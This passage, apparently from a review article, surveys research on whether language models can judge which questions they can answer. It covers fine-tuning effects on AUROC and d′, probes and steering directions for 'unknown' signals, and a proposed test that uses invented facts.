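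Training can also weaken the other kinds of signal. In a longer experiment on TriviaQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training on 5,000 facts lowered the AUROC of the yes/no judgement on new questions from 0.69 to 0.52. The AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.73 to 0.54, and that of semantic entropy was 0.53 afterwards. Accuracy on new questions also fell, from 67% to 55%, so the training did general damage. Three repeat runs with slightly different settings gave an AUROC of about 0.63 for the yes/no judgement, so the main run may exaggerate the loss.

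In Fu and colleagues' remedy, the model first learns facts by writing its own answers, and training corrects only the wrong name in each. They save copies of the model during this training and train a separate add-on to judge which questions each copy can answer. The same question might be labelled "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the add-on can't rely on memorising one label per question. In the last stage, the model learns to reason, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't.

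On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.60 after the gentler teaching, 0.77 with the add-on and 0.81 after the last stage. An existing method also reached 0.81 on the original model, so the new method preserved the signal through an update but did not improve on it.

The add-on needed retraining as the model continued to learn. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of the first round's add-on fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Monitoring AUROC alone would have missed most of the problem, because at the add-on's threshold, the share of the model's wrong answers that came from questions it had marked as answerable rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the add-on each round brought this share down to 20%.

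### Training the judgement itself

The last assumption in the table is that training can build self-knowledge into a model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, try to do this for yes/no judgements. They ask a model a question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies. A correct answer with a "yes" gets 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" gets 0, and any answer with a "no" gets 1.

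They score the judgement by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, F is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model with H = 0.8 and F = 0.4 scores about 1.1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0. Simple agreement would be misleading here. Gemini 3 Flash's judgement matched its result on 91% of trivia questions, the most of three commercial models, but it said "yes" to 96% of them, and its d′ of 0.68 was the lowest of the three.

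Training raised d′ in all five open models. In Qwen2.5-3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 and accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, so the training changed the model's ability to answer questions as well as its self-assessment.

A model could earn these points by learning which kinds of trivia are hard. To rule out one form of this, Park and colleagues first taught a model invented facts, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. They report that it became better at judging which of the invented facts it knew. Real-world popularity can't explain the improvement, because nobody has written about these facts elsewhere. The result also fits Fu and colleagues' finding that training a model's judgement can repair damage caused by training it on facts.

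Not every model benefits. Two Llama 2 models that Fu and colleagues trained to judge themselves stayed at an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, although they had learned new facts. None of these experiments tests a model that decides when to search. Showing that such a model acts on self-knowledge would require teaching it some facts, then checking that it stops searching for those but still searches for similar facts it wasn't taught.

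### One place or several

More than one of the assumptions in the table can hold at once, because most of the signals are derived from others. The model computes its token probabilities from the final hidden state, so that state contains any information about its confidence that the probabilities do. Sampling estimates the distribution over whole answers that these probabilities produce. A finished answer adds information about which of the possible answers the model gave.

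How much the answer adds depends on the task. On 440 mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues' trained judgement separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.60 from the question alone, 0.74 with three-quarters of the solution, and 0.91 with all of it. This test measures correctness, whereas their other test compared early scores with the model's own final yes or no. Much of the improvement came from the last quarter of the solution, which usually includes the result.

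The most effective layer can also differ between studies because each intervention measures something different. Restoring a yes/no reply worked best two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5, while steering abstention worked best in the middle layers of Gemma. Probes for correctness often work well from the middle of the network onwards, so the restoration result doesn't justify moving a probe to two-thirds depth.

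It is less clear whether any of these signals represents the model's own state. The interventions support the claim that models contain features and directions that change whether they answer or abstain. But those features and directions could represent something about the question, such as a famous name or a missing number, that usually predicts the model's chance of success.

Sadeghi and Becker found evidence that "unknown" probes detect something shared across models. They transferred the probe from each of three models to the other two, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over chance achieved by the receiving model's own probe, although the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. Probes that mainly detected gaps specific to one model should have lost more. The steering directions kept only 30% to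 79% of their effect when transferred.

Park and colleagues' results with invented facts suggest the opposite, as does the small advantage of a model's own states on questions where two models disagree. A sharper test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could write pairs of equally difficult invented facts, teach a model one of each pair chosen at random, and look for an internal signal that separates the taught facts from the rest without being fitted to any of them. The question's difficulty couldn't explain such a signal. If steering it made the model decline to answer questions about the facts it had learned and guess at the others, researchers would have good reason to call it a representation of what that model knows.
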